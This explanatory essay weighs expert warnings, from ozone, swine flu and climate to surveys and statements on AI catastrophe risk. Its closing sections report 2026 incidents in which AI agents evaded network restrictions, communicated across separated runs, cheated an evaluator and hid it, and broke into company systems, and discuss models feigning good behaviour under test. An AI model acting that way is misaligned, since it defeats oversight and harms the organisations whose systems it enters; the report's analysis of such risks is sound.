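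The review is useful evidence against the critics, who chose most of the examples themselves and still included real hazards such as acid rain and second-hand smoke. It can't show that false alarms are rare, because the 88 cases came largely from a few critics' books rather than from a full list of expert warnings.

### Why it is hard to keep score

If people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the outcome looks the same as if the warning had been groundless. Suppose someone thinks a warning is 50 percent likely to be right, and that a precaution would stop nine out of ten such disasters. If people take the precaution and no disaster follows, that person's estimate should fall only to about 47 percent. Critics were still calling ozone loss a false alarm in 1994, seven years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

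When a predicted harm doesn't happen, other evidence can sometimes show whether the warning was wrong or the response prevented the harm. Swine flu also failed to spread in countries that hadn't vaccinated their populations, so the American campaign can't be the reason it disappeared. No outbreaks followed when the NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA. Scientists measured the ozone loss before the treaty took effect, and traced it to chlorine. Without such evidence, it is better to score a warning as unknown than as false.

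People also remember an unrepresentative set of warnings. Suppose experts issued 100 warnings and 30 were right. If people remember 80 percent of the correct warnings and 10 percent of the mistaken ones, they will remember 24 successes and 7 failures, and conclude that experts are right 77 percent of the time. If mistakes are more memorable, as they may be when the government has vaccinated 40 million people unnecessarily, people will underestimate how often experts are right.

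The four cases here are also an unfair sample, because they were chosen to contrast with each other and most are famous. A fairer sample might be every warning that a national academy endorsed in a given decade. The climate projections are closer to such a sample, but they all concern one subject.

### When early agreement deserved weight

The cases show differences that people could have noticed at the time, though they can't provide a success rate. In 1976 a layperson could have found eminent scientists behind both the ozone warning and the swine flu warning. The ozone theory was a chain of steps that chemists could test one by one, and they had already tested several. The swine flu experts had good evidence that the virus had spread between people at one base. But they predicted a pandemic from a pattern in very few past cases, and the virus's failure to appear elsewhere was already evidence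 against that prediction.

She could also have asked exactly what the experts agreed on. At Asilomar and in the CDC's committee, they agreed that a disaster was possible. That was a good reason to investigate and take reversible precautions, as the Asilomar scientists did. Ford's advisers instead endorsed injections, which nobody could undo. A reader who saw only the unanimous vote would have greatly overestimated how likely the experts thought a pandemic was.

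Alexander's question about what evidence would change the plan is another useful test. Ozone researchers had an answer, because finding little chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere would have cast serious doubt on their theory. The WHO's officials should have had one too, and an outbreak like the Amsterdam choir's should have made them less certain. Once they had dismissed such evidence, their agreement deserved less weight. Choirs could still have taken the precaution of rehearsing with the windows open before the dispute was settled.

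## What AI experts agree and disagree about

In 1976 most members of the CDC's committee apparently thought a pandemic was unlikely, but the public saw only the decision to vaccinate everyone. People who read about AI instead face many differing estimates. Since 2023, different groups of experts have given median estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe ranging from about 0.1 percent to 25 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in who answered and what they were estimating.

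### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known figure is that AI researchers see a 5 percent chance of human extinction. It comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, which describes the survey in its *FAQ*. In autumn 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Their median estimate was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

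Many headlines mentioned only extinction, but respondents' estimates could also include futures in which humans survive under the permanent control of machines, and some respondents did describe outcomes other than extinction. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, though 48 percent of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

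Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the survey questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them are written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction. For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not all researchers expect. He also doubts that most respondents did a careful risk analysis. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part and regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would wipe anyone out. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from funders who campaign on extinction risk.

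Katja Grace, who leads the survey, thinks at least one survey should ask about extinction, because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about it. She also defends her method, pointing out that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that respondents received $50. About 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so committed campaigners can't have produced the result.

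Dietterich's complaint about assumptions doesn't apply to the main extinction question, because respondents weren't told to assume that human-level AI was coming. His doubt that they analyzed the question carefully is harder to answer. If people who have barely thought about a subject give the same figure as everyone else, many of them may just be choosing a small round number. Grace replies that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1 percent than 5, and that people who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or slightly higher figures.

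Only 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, which Grace considers normal for a survey of this size. Half of the respondents put the risk at 5 percent or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the rest, a third of AI researchers would still think the danger far from negligible, and Grace's checks make a bias that large unlikely.

The wording also affected the answers. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the main question. The median answer was 5 percent for the version about AI advances causing the disaster, but 10 percent for the version about human inability to control AI causing it. The second is only one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. The respondents were also inconsistent about timing. Their combined forecasts gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047,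 but an even chance of being able to do every job only by 2116.

Grace cites a more striking result from the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues. They gave some people examples of rare events, such as death by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". These people's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than estimates given in the usual way. Grace says she knows of only one study that has found this, but it is still a good reason not to treat 5 percent as a measurement. The survey of AI researchers is better evidence that many of them weren't willing to dismiss the danger.

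It is also getting old. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but Grace hadn't published the results by July 2025, when a forum user asked for newer figures (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). Her FAQ lists the 2024 results as "coming soon".

### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argue that it is a mistake to ask researchers for such probabilities at all, because this treats them as if they had special access to the future and hides how varied their concerns are. The team instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3 percent of the 3,718 people who answered named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs.

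The team published this survey in March 2026 but collected the answers in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, including social scientists who study AI and researchers who only apply it in other fields. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The final analysis includes 4,260 people, about 4 percent of those invited. Grace uses the 4 percent figure when she argues that her own survey is more reliable.

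The 3 percent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, lists all the categories in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Another 4 percent of answers were about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, and smaller groups mentioned superintelligent systems, unsafe AI or human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these categories come to at most 12 percent, since one answer could belong to several. That is more than the malicious use category alone, but nearly 25 percent of the answers mentioned some form of bad or careless use. However we group the answers, most researchers worried mainly about what people would do with AI.

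The two surveys don't contradict each other. A homeowner may worry most about the heating bill or the damp and still buy insurance against a small chance of fire. An AI researcher can likewise worry mostly about misinformation and still see a 5 percent chance of a permanent disaster. So O'Donovan and colleagues have good evidence that extinction doesn't preoccupy most AI researchers, but not that most of them consider it impossible.

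In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, about 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21 percent of the public. In a separate survey, 87 percent of respondents thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

### Safety leaders and forecasters

People who work on catastrophic risk full-time give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in the field asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

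The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their answers from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts gave one estimate for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

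| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Human inability to control AI causes the same | 10% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
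| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |

The way people were selected probably explains most of the difference between the safety leaders and the AI researchers, because the two groups estimated similar outcomes. People usually become leaders in AI safety because they already think the danger is serious. One critic of the summit survey complained that the organisers invited people who broadly agreed with one another and then asked them to read essays by prominent members of the same circle. The organisers accepted part of this criticism but thought the critic exaggerated the influence of the essays. The safety leaders also answered more than two years after the researchers, and their question wasn't limited to AI.

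The same panel gave both figures, so the difference between them comes from what its members had to assume. Someone who accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 30 percent chance and slow progress a 70 percent chance should put the overall risk at 4.4 percent. Someone who reverses those chances should put it at 7.6 percent. These two people agree about how dangerous AI would be in each case and disagree only about how fast it will progress.

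The definitions also cover different events. A disaster that killed a billion people would count for the expert panel even if humanity later recovered, but not for the safety leaders. Only the safety leaders' definition would include AI taking permanent control without killing anyone. One safety leader put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, so a newspaper could accurately describe that person as fairly calm or very worried, depending on which risk it reported.

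The panel agreed much more closely about smaller disasters. The median expert saw a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, who had given much lower estimates of extinction risk than AI specialists in the 2022 tournament, put the chance at 70 percent. The general public said 35 percent.

### Tools or agents

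*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academic AI researchers, to find the beliefs behind such estimates. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool, and tended to think it would have no goals of its own and we could always switch it off. The other saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

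Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, just as a doctor can think that newspapers exaggerate a disease and still want colleagues to study it.

Field also found that many respondents didn't know basic ideas from AI safety research. One of these is *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would try to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (According to the paper's abstract, only 21 percent had heard of it, which doesn't fit the detailed results.) The respondents who knew least about such ideas were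 the least worried.

Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their ideas better. That might help, but people may also be unfamiliar with those ideas because they weren't worried enough to read about them. Only about ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme. In AI Impacts' much larger survey, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or only slightly higher estimates than people who hadn't.

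The safety researchers in Field's sample, for their part, knew somewhat less than the others about ordinary machine learning. Each side can therefore accuse the other of lacking relevant expertise, and the layperson has to decide which group of experts the question belongs to, which is the difficulty Lewis described.

### Eight weeks of argument

If ignorance of the other side's arguments caused the disagreement, a long discussion should reduce it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this idea, run in April and May 2023. The 22 participants took part in an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement, which has put a lot of money into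 AI safety. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists.

Participants concerned about AI risk and sceptics had eight weeks to read, argue and forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned participants' median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The sceptics had little to do with even the small drop on the concerned side. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

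Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that laziness or misunderstanding explained the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought there was about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work.

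The participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's minds. They wanted ones that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A typical pair of opponents gave estimates 22.7 percentage points apart, and they expected learning the answer to narrow the gap to about 21.5 points.

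The two sides came much closer when they considered the next thousand years and included outcomes short of extinction, such as AI halving the population or making most people miserable. The concerned group put the chance of at least one such outcome at 40 percent, and the sceptics at 30 percent. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

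This disagreement rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity is hard to wipe out. They distrusted long chains of theoretical argument and wanted evidence of AI doing dangerous things. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent species to be just as bad for us. Forecasting questions about the next few years can't easily settle differences like these.

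Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. The study does show that well-informed people can argue carefully for weeks and barely change their views. The results also predate AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face by three years, so they don't show whether real incidents of that kind have changed the sceptics' minds.

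For both people who worry about AI and those who don't, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable, but it means that the opinions of ten people in either group may count for less than ten independent opinions.

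### Signed statements and public warnings

Many people know about expert concern from signed statements rather than surveys. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts that hundreds of leading researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

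The statement was good evidence that eminent people took the danger seriously, and it made the idea hard to dismiss as science fiction. But the signatories gave no probability. Someone who put the risk at 1 percent could sign as sincerely as someone who put it at 50 percent. We also can't work out what share of experts agreed, because nobody counted those who saw the statement and chose not to sign.

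In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the total soon passed 1,200.

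The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI development, in case people decide to do so. They did not call for an immediate slowdown, so even an employee who expects everything to go well could support the request as a precaution. Their personal comments differed a lot. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI was going to be as transformational as electricity, people should be more deliberate about how they introduced it.

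The warnings in September were much blunter. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and several other researchers at AI companies backed him, Common Dreams reported. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said that AI could kill everyone if it continued to develop, but also that "the risk from present models is low". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

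Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, notes that Christiano wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016. A layperson who reads four such warnings in a month shouldn't count them as four separate discoveries, because several of these people were responding to Coxon and some had worried about AI for years. The word "now" is the most informative part of Christiano's statement, because it suggests that something changed his mind about how soon the danger could arrive.

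The warnings met two kinds of resistance. Officials in the Trump administration said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Even someone who thought the risk was 50 percent could make this objection to slowing down. Other critics doubt the danger itself. Field reports that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent. In his July lecture, Narayanan doubted a quick leap to superintelligence, a milder position than LeCun's.

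### Do most researchers want to slow down?

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That would be accurate if 48 percent wanted to slow down and 4 percent wanted to stop, or if the figures were reversed. Safety researchers would also answer very differently from AI researchers in general. Without knowing who answered and what choices they had, we can treat the report only as weak evidence about what most AI researchers want.

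Earlier results were less clear. In the University College London survey, about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29 percent supported it, according to Tech Brew (2025). Field asked when we should build AI that does science better than the best human scientists, and found little agreement. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were divided. Opinion may well have shifted since 2024 because AI has improved a great deal, but measuring any shift would require asking a similar group the same question.

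### Where the agreement is and where it stops

Experts agree most about fairly modest claims. Fewer than 1 percent of the researchers surveyed by University College London thought AI couldn't improve people's lives. The researchers and the British public picked the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 1,013 AI experts by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in which both experts and the public wanted more regulation. Most of the 350 experts in a 2026 survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thought efforts to govern AI were failing.

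Support for taking catastrophic risk seriously as a subject of research is also fairly broad, though the 77 percent in Field's small survey falls short of an expert consensus. In a study of self-improving AI, 20 of the 25 specialists interviewed ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, according to the newsletter The Attack Surface. That group was small, and some people who consider a risk urgent may still think it unlikely to end in disaster.

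Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it could happen and what would cause it. They have even disagreed about whether today's methods can produce human-level AI. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. Only 27 percent of Field's respondents thought existing methods could produce AI that outperforms the best scientists. Both surveys predate a warning from more than a thousand employees of AI companies that their employers might be close to automating AI research, so the figures may be out of date.

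The most worried experts don't agree on what to do either. On balance, the 59 safety leaders wanted slightly less of their field's effort to go into preventing AI itself from taking over, and 43 of them wanted more to go into stopping people from using AI to seize power. Some experts also disagree about how much risk is too much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that more than half of respondents thought the risk of a catastrophic loss of control had reached a threshold they set for themselves. One might have set it at 0.1 percent and another at 20 percent. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the sceptics wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

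A layperson who wants to defer to the experts therefore has no single probability to adopt. She can reasonably believe that many AI researchers consider a catastrophe possible, but that the typical member of every group surveyed here, including the safety leaders, thinks it is less likely than not.

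## Whether the climate comparison holds for AI

Surveys of AI experts leave a layperson without a single probability to adopt, but some people who fear a catastrophe think the history of climate science tells her how to respond anyway. Their argument has two premises:

1. By the end of 1979, laypeople had good reason to believe the scientists who predicted warming, although nobody had detected it.
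2. Experts who warn of an AI catastrophe now resemble those scientists in the respects that made them worth believing.

If both premises are true, laypeople have good reason to believe the AI experts too. The record supports the first premise, at least for the direction and rough size of the warming, so the dispute is mostly about the second. Both groups gave early warnings that many people ignored, but this isn't enough to establish the second premise, because the same can be true of groundless warnings.

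The conclusion also depends on what the AI experts claim. Charney's group said the planet would warm if carbon dioxide kept rising. The typical AI expert in the surveys thinks a catastrophe is possible but less likely than not. A layperson who believes that expert should conclude that there is a risk, which is much weaker than concluding that a catastrophe is coming.

### Sceptics and deniers

Yampolskiy, whose own estimate of the risk is 99 percent, draws the parallel most directly. His *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) adapts a definition of climate change denial to cover "unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". He says that climate denial dangerously delayed governments' response and that AI risk denial could do the same. He uses "denial" mainly for the view that existing systems pose no risk. He calls people who doubt the danger of future superintelligent systems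 sceptics, because he accepts that the evidence for that danger is weaker and that nobody can test a system that doesn't exist.

His evidence of a consensus consists mainly of open letters with thousands of signatures, new research centres and new industry coalitions. These show that many people think AI safety deserves money and attention, but not that scientists agree about what AI will do to humanity, which his definition of denial also covers.

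Yampolskiy would rather count the views of safety researchers than those of AI researchers in general. He says that someone who knows about cement isn't necessarily an expert on where to put emergency exits. That is fair, but people choose their specialities partly because of what they already believe. Suppose 500 out of 10,000 AI researchers fear a catastrophe. If 80 percent of them go into safety research and only 1 percent of the others do, the safety field will have 495 members, 81 percent of them worried. That level of agreement would appear whether or not the fear was justified. Climate science had some protection against this problem in 1979, because most of Charney's group came from outside the subject.

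He is also inconsistent about authority. When sceptics say that most AI researchers aren't worried, he replies that this misrepresents the researchers and that it wouldn't matter anyway, since 2 + 2 would not equal 5 even if every mathematician believed it did. By the same reasoning, agreement among safety researchers can't make the danger real. He could more consistently say that the safety researchers' agreement counts for more because they have studied the question, but he would then need a reason to think they would have disagreed if the danger were imaginary.

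Yampolskiy lists dozens of objections to AI risk and answers most of them in a few sentences. A later survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), sorts sceptics' views by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that the sceptics are mistaken. On a complicated question with little data, some of the evidence ought to favour the sceptics. Climate scientists in the 1970s had evidence that haze was cooling the planet, and they became convincing partly by working out how large that effect was.

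Field also appeals to the delay that climate scepticism caused, but adds that undue alarm about AI could do harm and waste opportunities. This argument works only if the warning is right. Delay did harm in the climate case because the scientists were right about warming, whereas delaying the 1976 vaccination programme would have spared some Americans a vaccine injury. The possible harm from delay is a good reason to find out quickly whether a warning is true, but it isn't evidence that the warning is true.

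### A question without a field

Other people who take the danger seriously doubt that AI has the kind of experts the comparison requires. In *AI Timelines*, written in about 2021, Karnofsky says that no field of experts is devoted to the questions he cares about. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which later funded the adversarial collaboration. He put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, at more than 10 percent by 2036 and about 50 percent by 2060. He said that no expert consensus contradicted these estimates, but that none supported them in the way one supports action on climate change.

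Forecasting when powerful AI will arrive draws on computer science, neuroscience, economics and history, and no job or qualification covers them all. Karnofsky thinks that relying only on AI researchers for this forecast would be like asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. Both groups know part of the answer, but building a technology is different from predicting its effects. Forecasting a catastrophe is harder still, because it also depends on how companies, governments and armies behave.

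Karnofsky imagines a sceptic who finds the discussion small and insular and wants to wait for a mature field with a consensus like the one on climate. Karnofsky agrees with that description but gives three reasons not to wait. The first is that waiting could take too long. He asks readers to picture a world in which greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and climate science didn't exist. In that world, he argues, waiting decades for the field to form before cutting emissions would be a very bad idea.

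His second reason is that people are more likely to find the flaw in a claim if others take it seriously. Open Philanthropy wrote technical reports on the main arguments and commissioned outside reviews, and Karnofsky came away more convinced. Such reviews are useful, but Charney's group had the advantage of not being picked by the theory's proponents. His third reason is that anyone who always insists on a robust consensus will never be among the first to act on an important truth. This is true, but someone who drops the requirement will also act on many early claims that turn out to be false. Karnofsky accepts some risk of self-delusion.

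These arguments are for acting because of the stakes, and they don't depend on the climate analogy's second premise. Someone can agree with Karnofsky that AI lacks a mature field and still support precautions, but she can't cite expert consensus as the reason.

Knowledge of AI risk is still uneven among AI experts. A third of those in Field's survey had at most heard of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Almost every climatologist, by contrast, understands the greenhouse effect.

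### Is disagreement reassuring?

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares instead treat the lack of consensus as a sign of an immature field. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares say that experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how a machine works.

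Yudkowsky and Soares add that a field's immaturity is usually a sign of safety. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were far from building an atomic bomb. But AI companies can produce powerful systems without understanding them, because they train the systems rather than designing each part. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine physicists who could somehow grow ever larger bombs while disagreeing about how the bombs worked, a disagreement nobody would find comforting.

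Yudkowsky and Soares are right that disagreement among experts isn't comforting, but it is also very weak evidence of danger. An immature field would probably be divided whether or not the danger was real. Suppose experts would disagree this much 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 90 percent of the time if it weren't. Someone who initially gave the danger a 10 percent chance should lower that estimate to 9 percent after seeing the disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that disagreement proves their case. They tell readers to assess the arguments for themselves, which most laypeople were hoping the experts would do for them.

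Their nuclear comparison is less helpful because it concerns a weapon used for its purpose. They suppose that nearly every scientist who worked on the first atomic bomb would have agreed that an all-out nuclear war could well be catastrophic. Most AI researchers might agree just as readily that an AI built to kill people would be dangerous. The disputed question is whether AI could cause a catastrophe that nobody intended. A better comparison is the worry that the first atomic test would start an uncontrollable chain reaction, though physicists could do calculations about that risk.

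### The two cases side by side

The table shows where AI resembles early climate science. It uses the earlier checklist for judging a consensus, with some additions, and has two columns for climate because the evidence changed so much.

| | Climate in 1979 | Climate in 2021 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Carbon dioxide traps heat, by an amount physicists could calculate | The same physics, with observed effects | Training can produce unintended goals, but experts dispute the path from there to catastrophe |
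| Quantitative models | Five model runs and simpler calculations, giving 1.5 to 4.5 °C for a doubling | A narrower range, 2.5 to 4 °C | Forecasts of AI's abilities, but no tested model of catastrophe |
| Converging evidence | Laboratory physics, rising carbon dioxide, two separate modelling groups | Also the size and pattern of the warming | Experiments and real incidents for misbehaviour, mostly theory and analogy for catastrophe |
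| Shared standards | Degrees of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide | Also standard terms for likelihood | Rival definitions of loss of control |
| Diversity | Nine scientists, mostly outsiders | Authors from many countries and disciplines | International panels, but companies hold much of the evidence |
| Tested predictions | A few, such as cooling after an eruption | 14 of 17 early projections fitted, allowing for emissions | Warnings that agents would break out came true, but nobody can score forecasts of catastrophe |
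| Speed | Decades | Decades | Anything from years to centuries, depending on the expert |
| Reversibility | Oceans would hide warming until it was hard to avoid | Some further warming already unavoidable | People stopped the Hugging Face agents, but a permanent loss of control would be irreversible |

Climate change and AI differ most in the models available to forecasters. Charney's group could calculate that doubling carbon dioxide would cause a few degrees of warming, with a margin of error at each step. A forecaster of AI catastrophe has to judge whether AI will become powerful enough, have harmful goals, and escape control, and whether people will fail to stop it in time. If the forecaster gives each of these four steps a 70 percent chance, assuming the previous ones have happened, the chance of catastrophe is 24 percent. At 20 percent per step, it is 0.16 percent. These two results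 span nearly the whole range of medians in the expert surveys, and the difference between them comes from differences of opinion that no measurement has yet settled.

There is more evidence of a mechanism for AI risk than many sceptics allow, since researchers have watched trained systems pursue goals that nobody intended. But this evidence covers only part of the path to catastrophe. How fast or permanent a catastrophe would be does not change how likely it is, but it does affect how long people can safely wait to act.

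### Which date is the fair one?

People who compare AI with climate science often choose the date in climate science that suits their argument. A sceptic who demands the kind of evidence that the IPCC had in 2021 is asking for direct evidence of a harm that may come only once. Yampolskiy makes the opposite mistake when he calls doubters deniers. That word is a serious charge because climate scientists gathered evidence after 1979 that made it unreasonable, by 2021, to doubt that people had warmed the planet. In 1979 that doubt was still reasonable.

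Climate science in 1979 is a fairer comparison than climate science in 2021, since the argument is about believing a prediction before its effects have been detected. But the table shows that even the 1979 comparison is too generous to forecasters of an AI catastrophe, who have nothing like Charney's range. Their claim is closer to the prediction of warming as it stood between 1965 and the early 1970s. In 1965 President Johnson's advisers couldn't say how much warming to expect, and a few years later scientists were still working out whether carbon dioxide or haze would have the larger effect. Similarly, AI researchers know that growing abilities make misbehaviour more dangerous and that safeguards make it less so, but nobody can yet calculate which effect will be larger.

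A layperson in 1971 could reasonably have suspended judgment about the climate while supporting more research. Some people were warning of warming and others of an ice age, and she couldn't easily have told that the first group was right. The comparison therefore supports taking the AI warning seriously and investigating it, but it gives a layperson today no reason to think an AI catastrophe more likely than the experts do.

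Waiting may be more dangerous with AI than with climate change, however. Yampolskiy says climate change resembles a slow rise in AI's abilities, whereas a sudden leap to superintelligence would be like the planet warming by 100 degrees in a week. Suppose a danger is real and equally likely to strike in any of the next 40 years, and conclusive evidence will take ten years. The chance that the harm comes first is then 25 percent. If the danger is instead equally likely to strike in any of the next ten years, the chance is 50 percent even if conclusive evidence takes only five. Many experts doubt that the leap would be so sudden, so laypeople must also rely on uncertain authority to judge how quickly the danger would arrive.

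### What would count as direct evidence?

Strictly speaking, researchers can't directly observe an AI catastrophe until it happens. Climate scientists had an easier task because they could measure half a degree of warming, a small amount of the same thing, without waiting for 3 °C. To detect a coming AI catastrophe in the same way, researchers would need something they can measure while it is still small and that would be catastrophic if it kept growing.

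One possible measure is the time people need to regain control of an agent that has got around its restrictions. If this rose from hours to weeks as models improved, despite better safeguards, it would be evidence of the predicted harm. Another is how often agents obey an order to stop when they are able to ignore it. These measures could also provide evidence against the theory. If agents became far more capable and still obeyed, even with no sign that anyone was watching, a layperson should worry less.

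Such measurements would help only if the danger grew gradually. Some people fear an AI that would behave well until it was strong enough to win, so the measurements would look fine until it was too late. A layperson should be wary of that story, because good behaviour can't count against it. But she can't dismiss it, since models already distinguish some tests from real use. Researchers who want to check it have to design tests that models don't recognise, or look inside the models for signs that the good behaviour is feigned.

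Climate scientists also had to distinguish a signal from natural variability and then identify its cause. For AI, the counterpart of natural variability is ordinary failure, such as a software bug or a company that skimps on security. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, an investigator has to ask whether weak security is enough to explain it. Disputes about the incidents of 2026 are largely about what caused them.

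### What the 2026 incidents showed

The basic facts are no longer in much doubt. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by METR. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. Other leading AI companies also reported failures in their testing.

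According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), safety researchers had warned for years that such incidents were coming, and others had often dismissed the warnings as hypothetical or alarmist. This successful prediction should raise a layperson's opinion of the researchers, but by less if their critics would have predicted the same incident for other reasons.

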